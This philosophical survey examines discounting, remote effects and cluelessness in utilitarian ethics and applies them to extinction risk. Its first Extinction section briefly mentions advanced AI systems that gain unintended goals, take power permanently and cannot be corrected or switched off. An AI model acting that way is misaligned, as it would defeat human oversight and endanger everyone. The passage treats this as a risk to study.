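# Discounting, remote consequences and far-future catastrophic risk in utilitarian ethics

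## Utilitarian reasons for counting the far future less

According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone the act affects. Some of those people may live centuries from now, so the theory appears to make the far future very important. Yet many utilitarians have held that people can ignore effects in the very far future when deciding what to do. Economists, whose standard model for assessing public policy is itself a form of utilitarianism, routinely give later effects less weight than earlier ones. The issue matters most for events that could end human history, since most of the happiness at stake may lie centuries ahead.

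### Sidgwick on time and posterity

Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, made the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill more exact. He defined the greatest happiness as the largest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, counting animals as well as people. Where an act changes how many people will live, he thought the quantity to maximise was the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, so a larger population can be better even if each member is a little less happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic theory into eleven separable claims, one of which explicitly rules out counting only present people.

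Nobody can know all the effects of an act in advance. In an example from the same article, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes, killing the teenager. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly but do not blame her. Others judge an act by the consequences that the agent could reasonably expect. The usual way to make this exact is to calculate the act's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A measure with a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives then has the same expected value as one that is certain to save ten. An effect counts in proportion to its probability, regardless of when it occurs.

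Sidgwick began with a single life, and held it to be self-evident that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." A person may prefer a present good because it is more certain, but not merely because it is earlier. He then extended this impartiality to different people, arguing that one individual's good matters no more than another's from what he called the point of view of the universe. He therefore concluded, when considering how far the interests of posterity should count against those of the living, that from a universal point of view "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness."

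Sidgwick allowed effects on later people to count for less only because of uncertainty. Our effect on them is harder to predict than our effect on those around us, and there may be no later people to affect. Both are matters of probability, so a harm to posterity that was as certain as a harm today would count in full. He also thought that even someone who aims at universal good ought chiefly to look after a limited number of people, mostly those closest to him. But this is advice about where to direct one's efforts, and it does not reduce the value of a distant person's happiness.

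### Discounting and ignoring

Discounting a later effect means giving it less weight in the calculation, while ignoring it means leaving it out. A heavily discounted effect may make as little difference to a decision as an ignored one, unless the effect is large. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, a harm keeps about 37% of its weight after a century and about 0.7% after five centuries. A disaster that kills ten million people five hundred years from now would still weigh as much as one that kills about 70,000 today. Someone who ignores effects that remote would give the disaster no weight, even if it were a thousand times larger.

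Discounting and ignoring remote effects also rest on different grounds. Discounting requires some idea of how big an effect is and when it will come. The usual case for ignoring is either that effects die away, like ripples on a pond, or that nobody can trace them. If effects die away, leaving them out makes little difference. But effects that nobody can trace may be enormous, so a utilitarian who leaves them out needs a further argument that this does not bias the decision. It also matters whether ignoring is a working method or a claim about what counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most utilitarians treat total happiness as the standard of right action, not as a procedure to follow before acting. On that reading, a person might sensibly not think about the year 3000 at all, even though what happens then helps determine whether the act was right.

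"Remote" can also mean either distant in time or distant in the chain of causes. Some of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Its later effects are remote in time, but the causal chain is short and scientists understand it fairly well. The encyclopedia's article gives the opposite case. A man gives a friend a set of steak knives, their pattern reminds her of something horrible that her husband did, and she kills him with one of them. The death follows quickly, but no one could have foreseen the chain of events, and most people would say that the stabbing caused it, not the gift. The article sketches a theory, "proximate consequentialism", that would build this judgment into ethics by counting only those effects of which an act is the proximate cause in the legal sense. The theory would exclude many far-future effects regardless of their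 date, since most effects that last for centuries pass through other people's choices. It would also depart sharply from the utilitarian tradition, in which every effect of an act counts.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists who discount have a standard formula for how fast the weight should fall. It goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, whose practical question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* relates, was how much of its output a nation should save for the future. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, puts the general problem this way: how much consumption is it worth giving up today in order to have one extra unit of consumption at a given later date? Consumption covers the goods that people buy and also some that they do not, such as clean air, provided that an economist can put a reasonable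 price on them. The yearly rate at which the extra unit loses value is the consumption discount rate, and the Ramsey rule gives it as

consumption discount rate = ρ + ηg.

The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which well-being is discounted solely because it comes later. Sidgwick's principle implies a rate of zero, but other writers defend a positive rate.

The growth term, ηg, arises because people gain less from an extra unit of consumption as they get richer. Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how fast the gain shrinks. When a person's consumption rises by 1 per cent, the benefit of one more unit falls by about η per cent. (Formally, η = −c·u″(c)/u′(c), where u(c) is the well-being that a person gets from consuming c.) If consumption grows by g per cent a year, the benefit of an extra unit falls by about ηg per cent a year. Any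 pure time preference adds a further ρ per cent a year, so the total discount rate is ρ + ηg.

Suppose that people consume £30,000 each today, that this grows by 2% a year, that η is 1 and that ρ is zero. In a century they will consume about £217,000 each, or 7.2 times as much. With η at 1, the benefit of an extra pound is inversely proportional to what a person already consumes, so an extra pound will then do about 14% of the good that it does now. If ρ is 1% instead of zero, the figure drops to about 5%, and this further reduction does not depend on how rich anyone is.

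A utilitarian can accept the growth term without favouring the present. It applies to people who live at different times the same reasoning that leads utilitarians to give £100 to a poor person rather than a rich one. If later people turn out to be poorer than we are, g is negative, and an extra unit counts for more if it goes to them than if it goes to us. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney describes this kind of discounting as using time as a proxy for economic growth, and concludes that time is at best a poor proxy in climate policy.

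Some economists prefer to take the discount rate from market returns. Money that earns 5% a year grows more than 130-fold in a century, so they argue that a project returning less than this wastes funds that could have done more for the same future people. Greaves replies that the return on other investments helps to decide which project to fund for the sake of the future, but that the Ramsey rule remains the right test of whether a project is better than consuming the money now.

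Neither ρ nor ηg allows for the possibility that no one will be alive to receive the benefit, which was the second half of Sidgwick's exception. If humanity has a yearly chance h of coming to an end, the hazard rate, then a benefit due in a hundred years has an expected value of (1 − h)¹⁰⁰ times its full size. The discount rate becomes roughly ρ + h + ηg, and authors sometimes report ρ and h as a single number. Greaves notes that the 0.1% a year which appears as pure time preference in the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change is really an allowance for extinction. But someone who thinks pure time preference indefensible should still accept h, because it follows from calculating the benefit's expected value. The philosopher Toby Ord takes roughly this position. According to the essay *The discount rate is not zero*, he would discount only for what he calls the "catastrophe rate".

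### Extinction

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, mention two kinds that would leave survivors: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an advanced AI that permanently takes power from humans. They also list AI among the possible causes of extinction, along with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The worry about AI is that people may build systems more capable than themselves, fail to give them the intended goals, and then be unable to correct them or switch them off. The systems' original goals might then stay in place for good. Those who expect this danger within decades do so mainly because they expect such capable systems by then.

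A catastrophe of this kind would be near in time, so discounting would only slightly reduce the weight of the loss to people alive today. At 1% a year, deaths thirty years from now keep about 74% of their weight. Discounting can reduce the weight of later losses much more. Schmidt and Barrett report one estimate on which, if humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁴, or about 10,000 for every person now living. They advise treating such figures with great caution, but the loss of future lives could clearly be far greater than the loss of present ones.

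Whether those missing lives count as a loss depends on whose well-being we count. An impersonal view counts the well-being of everyone who might ever exist, so extinction is bad partly because it prevents so many happy lives. Sidgwick's rule of multiplying the number of people by their average happiness is one such view. The simplest person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, extinction is still a disaster for the billions it kills, but the unborn don't count, whatever the discount rate.

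On the impersonal view, the growth term does not reduce the loss from extinction, even though future people will probably be richer. The term ηg measures how little an extra pound would add to the life of someone who is already well off, whereas extinction takes away the whole life. A person who consumes 7.2 times as much as we do gains less from another pound, but this does not mean that her life contains less well-being than ours, and it probably contains more. Valuing her life in money makes no difference if the analyst does it consistently. Each pound brings her about a seventh of the benefit that it brings us, so it takes about seven times as many pounds to match the well-being in a life like ours. Discounting at 2% for a century then divides that figure by about seven, so the growth term cancels out.

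The rule also presupposes conditions that extinction violates. Greaves stresses that economists derive it for small changes to a given path of consumption, and Ramsey assumed that the same number of people would live however much the nation saved. Extinction would be a very large change, and it would remove the population. To compare a world with later people to one without them, one has to return to the underlying theory of value and ask what their lives are worth. The growth term still applies only to the costs of a programme to prevent extinction, since people of different wealth, at different dates, would have to consume less.

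The remaining reasons are pure time preference, the chance that humanity will end anyway, and the claim that such distant effects fade away or cannot be traced. It matters a great deal whether any of these gives a utilitarian good grounds for counting extinction for less. In *Robust longterm comparisons*, Ord points out that comparisons of permanent effects such as extinction are usually extremely sensitive to ρ. If each year of humanity's existence has the same value before discounting, then at 1% a year even an endless future counts for only about as much as the next hundred years would undiscounted. At 0.1% it counts for about as much as the next thousand, and at zero the total is limited only by how long humanity lasts.

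## Moore and Smart: the assumption that remote effects fade

In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that anyone who judges acts by their results has to assume that distant effects will not usually outweigh nearer ones. He admitted that this assumption still needed a proof.

### Moore on the infinite future

G. E. Moore shared Sidgwick's impartiality, but he did not measure goodness by pleasure alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he thought personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty were by far the most valuable things. In *Principia Ethica*, he took "I ought to do this" to mean that doing it will produce the most good possible.

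That definition makes duty very hard to know. To show that an act is a duty, Moore argued, a person would have to know every event that the act will affect "throughout an infinite future", and how good or bad each event is. She would need to know the same about every alternative, including acts that never crossed her mind, because, as Moore pointed out, we admit that people can fail in their duty by not thinking of what they might have done. Nobody knows this much, so he concluded that ethics cannot supply a list of duties. It might still be possible to work out which of the few acts that a person is likely to consider will have the best results.

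Two acts may leave the universe different for all time, and any permanent difference bears on which of them was better. But we know enough about causes to compare their effects only over a fairly short period. Moore remarked that no one relies on a forecast that goes more than a few centuries ahead, and that we generally think we have acted rationally if we have secured a balance of good over a few years, months or days. Suppose that lending money to a friend will do more good over the next ten years than refusing. We can conclude that lending is probably better on the whole only if we assume that the effects after ten years will not usually reverse the result, an assumption Moore called a "large postulate".

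Moore argued that our "utter ignorance of the far future" does not justify us in calling the act with the better near effects even probably right. Later writers have disputed this, arguing that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Moore wanted a positive reason to believe that the later effects would be small, and he sketched one.

Moore argued that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever act the person had chosen. The immediate effect of an act is usually a prominent change in a small area, such as keeping a friend out of debt. After long enough, its effects seem to be only trifling changes spread over a very wide area. Most things that matter greatly for good or evil are prominent changes, so the later effects may hardly matter. In most cases, he thought, "it will be all the same a hundred years hence", at least as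 far as anything very good or very bad is concerned.

Moore suggested only that this line of thought might justify the postulate. He said that a study of how an event's effects become neutral with time might prove it, but he did not carry one out. Without a proof, he held, we have no rational ground for saying that one act is even probably right and another wrong. He then adopted the postulate and asked what practical ethics could achieve with it. He concluded that it could establish only generalisations about the near future, which resemble an engineer's claim that a bridge of a certain design will probably carry a certain load, but are much less reliable.

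### Ripples in the pond

In Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*, J. J. C. Smart wrote the essay in favour and Williams the essay against. Smart asked readers to picture everything that would follow from each of two acts and to say which total a benevolent person would prefer. He expected the objection that nobody can picture the total future because it is infinite, and replied that it is finite, since all sentient life on earth will eventually end. He added that in practice we do not normally need to consider very remote consequences, because they "approximate rapidly to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

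Smart wanted this postulate because we usually do not know whether an act's consequences in the distant future will be good or bad, so we cannot know what to do unless we can leave them out. "I do not know how to prove such a postulate", he wrote, though he found it plausible enough. He added that if it were false, non-utilitarians would also have a problem. Sir David Ross, for example, recognised several basic duties, including a duty to do good to others, and anyone who accepts that duty needs some idea of which acts do good.

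This reasoning explains why a utilitarian would like the postulate to be true, but it is not evidence for it. If the postulate is false and nothing can replace it, we are left with Moore's sceptical conclusion that we do not know which acts are even probably right. Smart's point about Ross shows that the difficulty is a poor reason for preferring Ross's theory to utilitarianism, but it does not make the postulate more likely to be true. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, saw no good reason to believe the postulate and argued that consequentialists can do without it.

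Smart's essay contains a case that does not fit the assumption that remote effects fade. He discusses the nursery rhyme in which a missing nail leads to the loss of a shoe, then a horse, a rider, a battle and finally a kingdom, so the effect grows at every step. Smart accepted that the blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong, since a little more care would have prevented great harm, although he thought blaming the man much would do no good. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives a slower example, in which a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. A few such cases cannot refute a claim about what usually happens, but they show that small acts can have very large effects long afterwards. The claim therefore needs evidence about how often this occurs, and neither Moore nor Smart supplied any.

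### What "fading" could mean

Smart gave three accounts of what happens to an act's later effects. In some places he said that they tend to zero, in others that they "cancel one another out", and in others that we do not know whether they will be good or bad. Each account gives a different reason for ignoring these effects.

Suppose first that effects shrink over time. A new playground gives the children of a town 100 units of happiness in its first year, and wear and tear reduces the benefit by 10% every year after that. After n years the yearly benefit is 100 × 0.9ⁿ units, so after fifty years it falls to about half a unit. The total benefit over all time is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1,000 units, and only about 5 of those come after the first fifty years. A planner who ignored those later years would underestimate the total by about half a per cent.

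Now suppose someone burns the last copy of a poem, which would have given its readers one unit of happiness every year. The loss in the first year is only a hundredth of the playground's first-year benefit. But the yearly loss never shrinks, and after a thousand years the total equals all the good the playground will ever do. A planner who stopped counting after fifty years would record 50 units of that total and miss the other 950.

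Moore's argument that effects become trifling does support the claim that they shrink, but it helps a utilitarian less than it helped him. He said that the later changes are small and spread over a very wide area. A utilitarian cares about the total benefit, which stays the same if each person benefits a tenth as much but ten times as many people benefit. Moore may have been able to avoid this problem, since he denied that the value of a whole always equals the sum of the values of its parts. The pond analogy has the same ambiguity. A ripple gets lower partly because friction uses up its energy and partly because the same energy spreads around a longer circle, but only the loss from friction resembles a fall in total happiness.

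Effects might instead persist but cancel each other out. Smart's example is an ordinary couple deciding whether to have a child. In a thousand years they might have a great many descendants, so their choice could make an enormous difference to who exists. Smart thought they need not worry about this if ecological forces determine the future population of the world. He reasoned that if they have no descendants, other people will have more than they otherwise would, and there is no reason to expect one family's descendants to be happier than another's.

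In the essay's ninth section, "Utilitarianism and the future", Smart appealed to cancelling in the case of a man deciding whether to seduce his neighbour's wife. One of their remote descendants might greatly benefit the human race, but it is no less probable that one would do it great harm. These probabilities balance even though the actual effects may not, since a benefactor could be born without a villain to offset him. The man should therefore decide by the unhappiness he can foresee.

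Finally, effects might persist at full size but be unpredictable. Harris's *Summary* of *The scope of longtermism*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, distinguishes this from shrinking. Thorstad uses "rapid diminution" for the possibility that our acts have no persistent effects, and "washing out" for the possibility that they have such effects but we cannot predict them. Learning more about an effect that has shrunk to almost nothing will make no difference to a decision, but if an effect was only unpredictable, a person who learns which way it is likely to go has to put it back into the calculation.

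### Extinction

If the world's population stayed at about eight billion and people lived for eighty years on average, about 100 million people would be born each year. If humanity died out today instead, 100 million births would be lost in the first year and another 100 million in the thousandth. The yearly loss would continue until the date when humanity would have ended anyway.

Extinction therefore resembles the burnt poem rather than the playground, and none of Moore's grounds for the postulate covers it. It would not be a trifling change spread over a wide area, and things would not be all the same a hundred years later. Moore also relied on other circumstances to swamp an act's effects over time, but those circumstances are largely what other people go on to do, and after extinction there are no other people. Smart's reason for telling ordinary parents not to worry fails too, because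 other families can have more descendants if one dies out, but nobody would be left to replace them if they all did, unless another species eventually evolved to take humanity's place.

It remains uncertain whether the missing lives would have been good, a doubt Moore took seriously. He found that he could show murder generally has bad results only by assuming that most people would go on living. If murder became so common that it soon wiped out the human race, he wrote, one could prove this bad only by refuting pessimism, the view that human life is on the whole an evil, and nobody had conclusively proved or refuted that view. He set the case aside because there was "no hope of exterminating the race". That was reasonable for murder in 1903, but it doesn't apply to a danger that could kill everyone.

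So Moore left it open whether extinction would be bad, which is different from saying that its later effects can be ignored. If pessimism were true, the absence of people in every later century would count strongly in favour of extinction and would still be the largest item in the calculation. Smart drew a similar consequence from negative utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should only try to minimise suffering. Its followers would have to approve of a "benevolent world exploder", who would prevent all future misery, and Smart doubted that many people would accept a doctrine that implied this.

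*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* extends the doubt to anyone who thinks extinction is bad because of its very distant effects. According to this essay, nobody can justifiably claim that a nuclear war, or even the end of humanity, is more likely to do harm than good a billion years from now. That may be right, since we know hardly anything that bears on what would exist by then. But someone who accepts it could still expect most people born in the next three centuries to have lives worth living, and doubt about effects a billion years away is no reason to leave those people out. At 100 million births a year, 30 billion people would be born in that time, nearly four times the present population.

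### Smart's exception for human survival

Smart did not apply his postulate to extinction. Straight after introducing it, he asked whether the consequences of an act diminish to zero, and imagined Adam and Eve deciding whether to have a child. If they have one, and their descendants are happy, the consequences never get smaller. If they stay childless, humanity dies with them and "a limitless accretion of human happiness" is lost. They cannot know in detail what will happen to their descendants, but Smart thought this would not matter if they had some reason to expect each generation to be more happy than not.

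Smart concluded that utilitarians need the postulate except in what he called "all or nothing" situations. His two examples were Adam and Eve, and anyone in a position to end all human life. Norcross rightly introduces the postulate as a claim about most cases, but his quotation from the passage omits this exception, so a reader who relies on it would not learn that Smart had excluded extinction.

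In the ninth section Smart went further. He asked why future generations should not matter as much as present ones, and called it "temporally parochial" to deny that they do. To the objection that future people will only probably exist, he replied by asking whether the objector would ignore a probable population on a strange island before using it for bomb tests. He then repeated that a utilitarian can normally treat distant effects as tending to zero, but gave nuclear war as an obvious exception. He argued that a statesman who contemplates such a war has to consider effects perhaps millions of years ahead if there is some probability, "even a small one", that it will destroy the entire human race. Even a less drastic war, he thought, might have important consequences for hundreds of years. He applied the same reasoning to flights to other planets, which might harbour viruses or bacteria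 to which life on earth has no immunity.

In the same section, Smart also mentions an ultra-intelligent machine that could design a still more intelligent one, an idea he took from the statistician I. J. Good. He was interested in whether a utilitarian should give precedence to the happiness of such a machine if it were conscious and superior to us. He did not treat it as a danger to human survival.

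Another passage in the section seems to point the other way. Smart wrote that the future is so dim that a man would have to be mad to sacrifice the present for it in a big way. He had in mind tyrants who starve or enslave millions for the sake of a future Utopia. He accepted that it would be right to cause tens of millions of deaths if we knew this was the only way to save hundreds of millions of people from death and greater misery, but he held that we never know this. He suggested that neither Jeremy Bentham nor Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation.

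The two passages are compatible. A plan for Utopia succeeds only if a long series of predictions about technology and politics comes true, but the case against risking extinction requires only that there would otherwise be later people and that their lives would be good on the whole. Smart's warning still applies to measures against extinction that demand great sacrifices with little evidence that they would work.

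The postulate, as Smart states it, therefore does not justify ignoring extinction. Moore made no explicit exception, but he claimed only that later effects do not generally reverse the balance of nearer ones, and extinction is an atypical case.

### Acts that slightly change the risk

Very few people will ever be in the statesman's position. Most of us can at best slightly change the probability of a catastrophe, and the effects of a small act need not last just because the effects of the catastrophe would. The expected effect of such an act is the change in probability multiplied by the loss. If extinction would prevent 100 million births a year for a thousand years, the loss is 100 billion lives. An act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion then saves 100 lives in expectation. Smart's own standard was to maximise "the probable benefit", meaning expected value, so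 he could not exclude this benefit merely because success is so improbable.

A person does need some reason to think that her act lowers the probability rather than raises it. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus changes, very slightly, who meets whom that day. Through a long chain of events this might decide whether a war breaks out in the next century, but she has no idea which choice makes the war more likely. She is in the same position as the man with his neighbour's wife, so she can leave extinction out of her decision. An engineer who finds a fault in a missile warning system, by contrast, has good reason to think that repairing it makes an accidental nuclear war less likely, and the causal chain is short.

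Moore's point about other circumstances applies here too. A colleague might have found the fault next week, in which case the engineer's repair makes little difference. Or the repair might prevent one war, but another catastrophe could end humanity fifty years later, and the chance of this increases the further ahead we look. The engineer should allow for both possibilities when she estimates how much good the repair will do. Her estimate may then be very small, but she would be basing it on the facts of her case, which the postulate does not require.

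## Norcross's prisoners and Lenman's bandit: consequences that nobody can trace

According to consequentialist theories, including utilitarianism, only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Nobody can predict most of those consequences. Norcross, who rejected Smart's postulate that remote effects fade away, argued that a consequentialist can still choose rationally by considering only the foreseeable effects, even if she accepts that the unforeseeable ones may be far larger. James Lenman disagreed, arguing in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that our inability to predict most consequences is fatal to consequentialism.

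### Choosing for Smith

Norcross imagined a visitor on a humanitarian mission to a dictatorship. The dictator, whom she has reason to trust, tells her she can decide whether a political prisoner called Smith lives or dies. If she refuses to choose, Smith dies. Elsewhere in the palace, someone is tossing a coin to settle how her choice will affect a second prisoner, Jones. If the coin lands heads, Jones will share Smith's fate. If it lands tails, Jones will live if Smith dies and die if Smith lives. The visitor will never learn how the coin landed.

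If she chooses life, Smith certainly lives and Jones has an even chance, so the expected number of lives saved is 1.5. If she chooses death, it is 0.5. Norcross then added a third prisoner, Wilson, with his own coin, which raises the two figures to 2 and 1. Choosing life can now turn out worse. There is a one-in-four chance that both coins land tails, in which case only Smith lives, whereas choosing death would have saved the other two. Norcross thought this should not change her decision, and that her choice would be just as clear if seven million other prisoners depended on it.

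He gave no figures for the largest case, but they are easy to work out if each prisoner has a separate coin.

| Other prisoners | Expected lives saved by choosing life | Expected lives saved by choosing death | Chance that life saves more | Chance that death saves more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 7,000,000 | 3,500,001 | 3,500,000 | 50.015% | 49.985% |

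(With one other prisoner, the two choices save equally many people in the remaining half of cases.)

Suppose that H of the seven million coins land heads and T land tails. Choosing life saves Smith and H others, while choosing death saves T others. Smith's life affects which choice saves more people only if H and T are equal, and the chance of that is about √(2 ÷ (π × 7,000,000)), or 0.03%. Heads and tails are otherwise equally likely to be ahead, so the other 99.97% splits evenly between the two choices. Choosing life therefore has a 49.985% + 0.03% = 50.015% chance of saving more people.

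The totals will usually differ widely, by about 2,100 lives on average. But every sequence of tosses that favours choosing life by some number of other prisoners has an equally probable counterpart, with every coin reversed, that favours choosing death by the same number. These pairs cancel in the expected value, leaving a gain of one life, Smith's.

Norcross suspected that people lose confidence in the calculation because one life seems trivial beside seven million. Williams had contrasted an agent who thinks some situations are so monstrous that it no longer matters morally what happens with a consequentialist, who would distinguish even between massacring seven million people and seven million and one. Norcross replied that if there were no moral difference, an Allied soldier arriving at Auschwitz would have no moral reason to prevent one last murder.

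The visitor knows how the coins work, an advantage that most of us lack. Norcross conceded that his example does not exactly model our ignorance of the future, where the probabilities are not all one or one-half, but he thought a more complicated example would make the same point.

### The bandit and the unborn

The case in which a doctor saves an ancestor of Hitler is based on Lenman's story. In his version the ancestor is Angie, who lives in what is now southern Germany a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. A bandit called Richard kills everyone else in her village but spares her on a whim. Angie need not be special, as Shiller explains in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Hitler's family tree has something like 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation, vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places each. Most people of that era who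 had any descendants in the twentieth century could count Hitler among them.

Sparing a pregnant woman affects who is born later, but so do trivial acts. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they make other people a few seconds earlier or later. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child grows up, does different things, and in turn affects who else is born. Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, adds that it is enough if a few of these people matter to history, as Hitler, Lenin and Mao did.

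Effects of this kind probably do not actually cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. The average distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The same rule applies to Norcross's prisoners. If there were 28 million of them instead of seven million, the average gap between the two totals would double to about 4,200 lives. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

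Lenman used this point against consequentialism as a whole. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, and the foreseeable consequences are only a tiny part of the actual ones, then it is almost impossible to tell whether most morally significant acts are right. These acts include Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which also changed who was later born. But we know that Hitler acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false.

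A consequentialist can avoid this conclusion by judging acts by their expected value. The Holocaust would foreseeably kill millions of people, and there was no reason to expect its untraceable effects to be better than those of not carrying it out. The same standard explains why we would not condemn Johann Kühberger, who, according to a story that Mogensen (2019) repeats in *Maximal cluelessness*, as a boy saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger had no way of knowing what Hitler would become.

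Lenman replied that a consequentialist could justify deciding by expected value only by showing that this leads to better actual results, which nobody can know. One answer in the MIT notes is that expected value may itself be the standard of right action, because it better reflects what morality is about. Expected value also has some connection with actual results when many people follow it. A single visitor who chooses life for Smith does hardly better than chance. But if seven million visitors each faced a separate case like hers, always choosing life would save seven million more people in expectation than always choosing death, and would have about an 84% chance of actually saving more, provided that the coins were fair and independent.

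In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) gives a further reason not to rely on actual consequences. An act that nobody performs has none, so a consequentialist has to ask what would have happened if someone had performed it. If the world involves chance, there may be no answer. Hájek imagines a psychopath who considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin. If he did so, billions of people might die, with a probability of one-half, but it is not true that they would die. A theory based on probabilities can explain why connecting the device is so wrong, whereas a theory based only on what would happen cannot.

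### The dog on the beach

Lenman also doubted that unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. In his example, as Cowen describes it, the Allies are planning D-Day and must choose between two French beaches. One beach is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but the planners have no idea which. They do know that if they land at beach A, a dog will break its leg. If the unknown effects cancel in expectation, the planners should choose beach B to spare the dog. Lenman thought that the dog's injury gives them at best an extremely weak reason to do so, because the difference between the beaches, if they knew it, would far outweigh the injury.

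To treat the unknown effects as cancelling, the planners must think that each beach is equally likely to be the better one. Their only basis for this is that they have no more reason to favour one than the other. Under the principle of indifference, we should assign equal probabilities in such cases, but Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers of probability do. Greaves illustrates the usual objection with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. If we have no evidence about whether the book is red, the principle seems to give red a probability of one-half. But we also have no evidence favouring red over any other colour, so if we distinguish ten colours, the principle seems to give red a probability of one-tenth. The probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and the principle includes no rule for dividing them.

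Cowen explains our reaction to the dog with his Principle of Roughness. When two complex options seem roughly equal, a small improvement to one need not make it better overall. Someone who thinks Beethoven and Mozart are about equally great need not change her mind if a scholar discovers a lovely two-minute piano piece by Beethoven, but fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth would probably convince her that Beethoven was greater. Cowen therefore replaces the dog with a hundred civilians who will die if the Allies land at one of the beaches. The planners should obviously choose the other beach, though they know no more than before about which beach is better for winning the war.

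This is good evidence that uncertainty about the war is not what makes the dog seem irrelevant, since the uncertainty is the same in both cases. It is less clear why a hundred lives should stand out against the outcome of a world war when a dog's leg does not. The expected value account is simpler, since both count in full and either can break an exact tie. The MIT notes make the same point about Lenman's "drop in the ocean", arguing that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. Letting the dog decide may seem absurd mainly because real planners are almost never exactly undecided, and would do better to look for more information about the beaches.

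Cowen's second variation supports this diagnosis. Suppose the planners know that beach A would be better for the campaign in a windstorm, which is very unlikely at that time of year. They know nothing else about which beach is better. Cowen argues that, other things being equal, they should choose beach A. A little knowledge about a major consequence is enough to guide the decision, and he thinks we nearly always have at least that much.

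### Whether cancelling needs the principle

Greaves accepts that the principle of indifference is false in its most general form, and that nobody yet knows exactly how to restrict it. But she thinks Lenman goes too far in rejecting all reasoning of this kind. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, you should give heads a probability of one-half. A doctor's estimate of how likely a patient is to have a disease also depends on what probabilities it was reasonable to start from before the evidence came in, and statisticians usually choose starting probabilities that favour no hypothesis. Someone who refused to make any such assumption would have no grounds for accepting the doctor's estimate.

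Greaves thinks the reasoning also clearly works in the case of the old lady. For each of the countless stories in which helping her across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exact counterpart, just as plausible, in which *not* helping her does. If we give the two stories in each pair equal probabilities, the untraceable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

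Her argument needs a weaker assumption than the principle that causes trouble with the book. The probability of a dictator could be 1% or 60%, so long as helping the old lady does not change it. Similarly, someone who cannot decide whether the book has a one-half or a one-tenth chance of being red can still be confident that the chance is the same on Monday as on Tuesday. It also does not matter how we divide up the possibilities, because swapping the two acts turns each story about the old lady into its counterpart, however finely we separate the stories.

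The remaining assumption is that if we have no reason to think an act makes an outcome more likely rather than less, we should treat it as doing neither. Everyone needs this assumption except the visitor in Norcross's case, who already knows that the coins are fair. Greaves points out that without it we could not criticise someone who was 90% confident that an act would have a particular unforeseeable effect, while admitting that he had no reason to think so. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, holds that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot do without it in any practical reasoning. If that is right, the difficulty is no reason to prefer a different moral theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, similarly argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than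 scepticism about knowledge should trouble people who believe in a mind-independent world.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, denies that any assumption is necessary. It argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life, and that our ignorance of the long run is not a reason against saving the child. This is a sensible answer to someone hesitating over whether to save the child. But an act's expected value includes all its possible outcomes, so putting it at exactly one life in effect assumes that the unknown outcomes cancel out.

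Shiller offers a different kind of reason for leaving out the later effects of ordinary acts, based on how chance events accumulate. He imagines two coins, one of which lands heads 98% of the time and the other tails 98% of the time. Someone tosses one of them repeatedly, but switches to the other whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The first toss has a 98% chance of going the first coin's way, which is 48 percentage points better than even. Each later toss keeps 96% of the previous toss's advantage, so by the hundredth toss less than one point is left. Shiller thinks that Richard's mercy may have been like choosing the first coin. It made Hitler's birth possible, but so many other chance events intervened over the next two thousand years that it may hardly have changed the probability that someone like Hitler would come to power.

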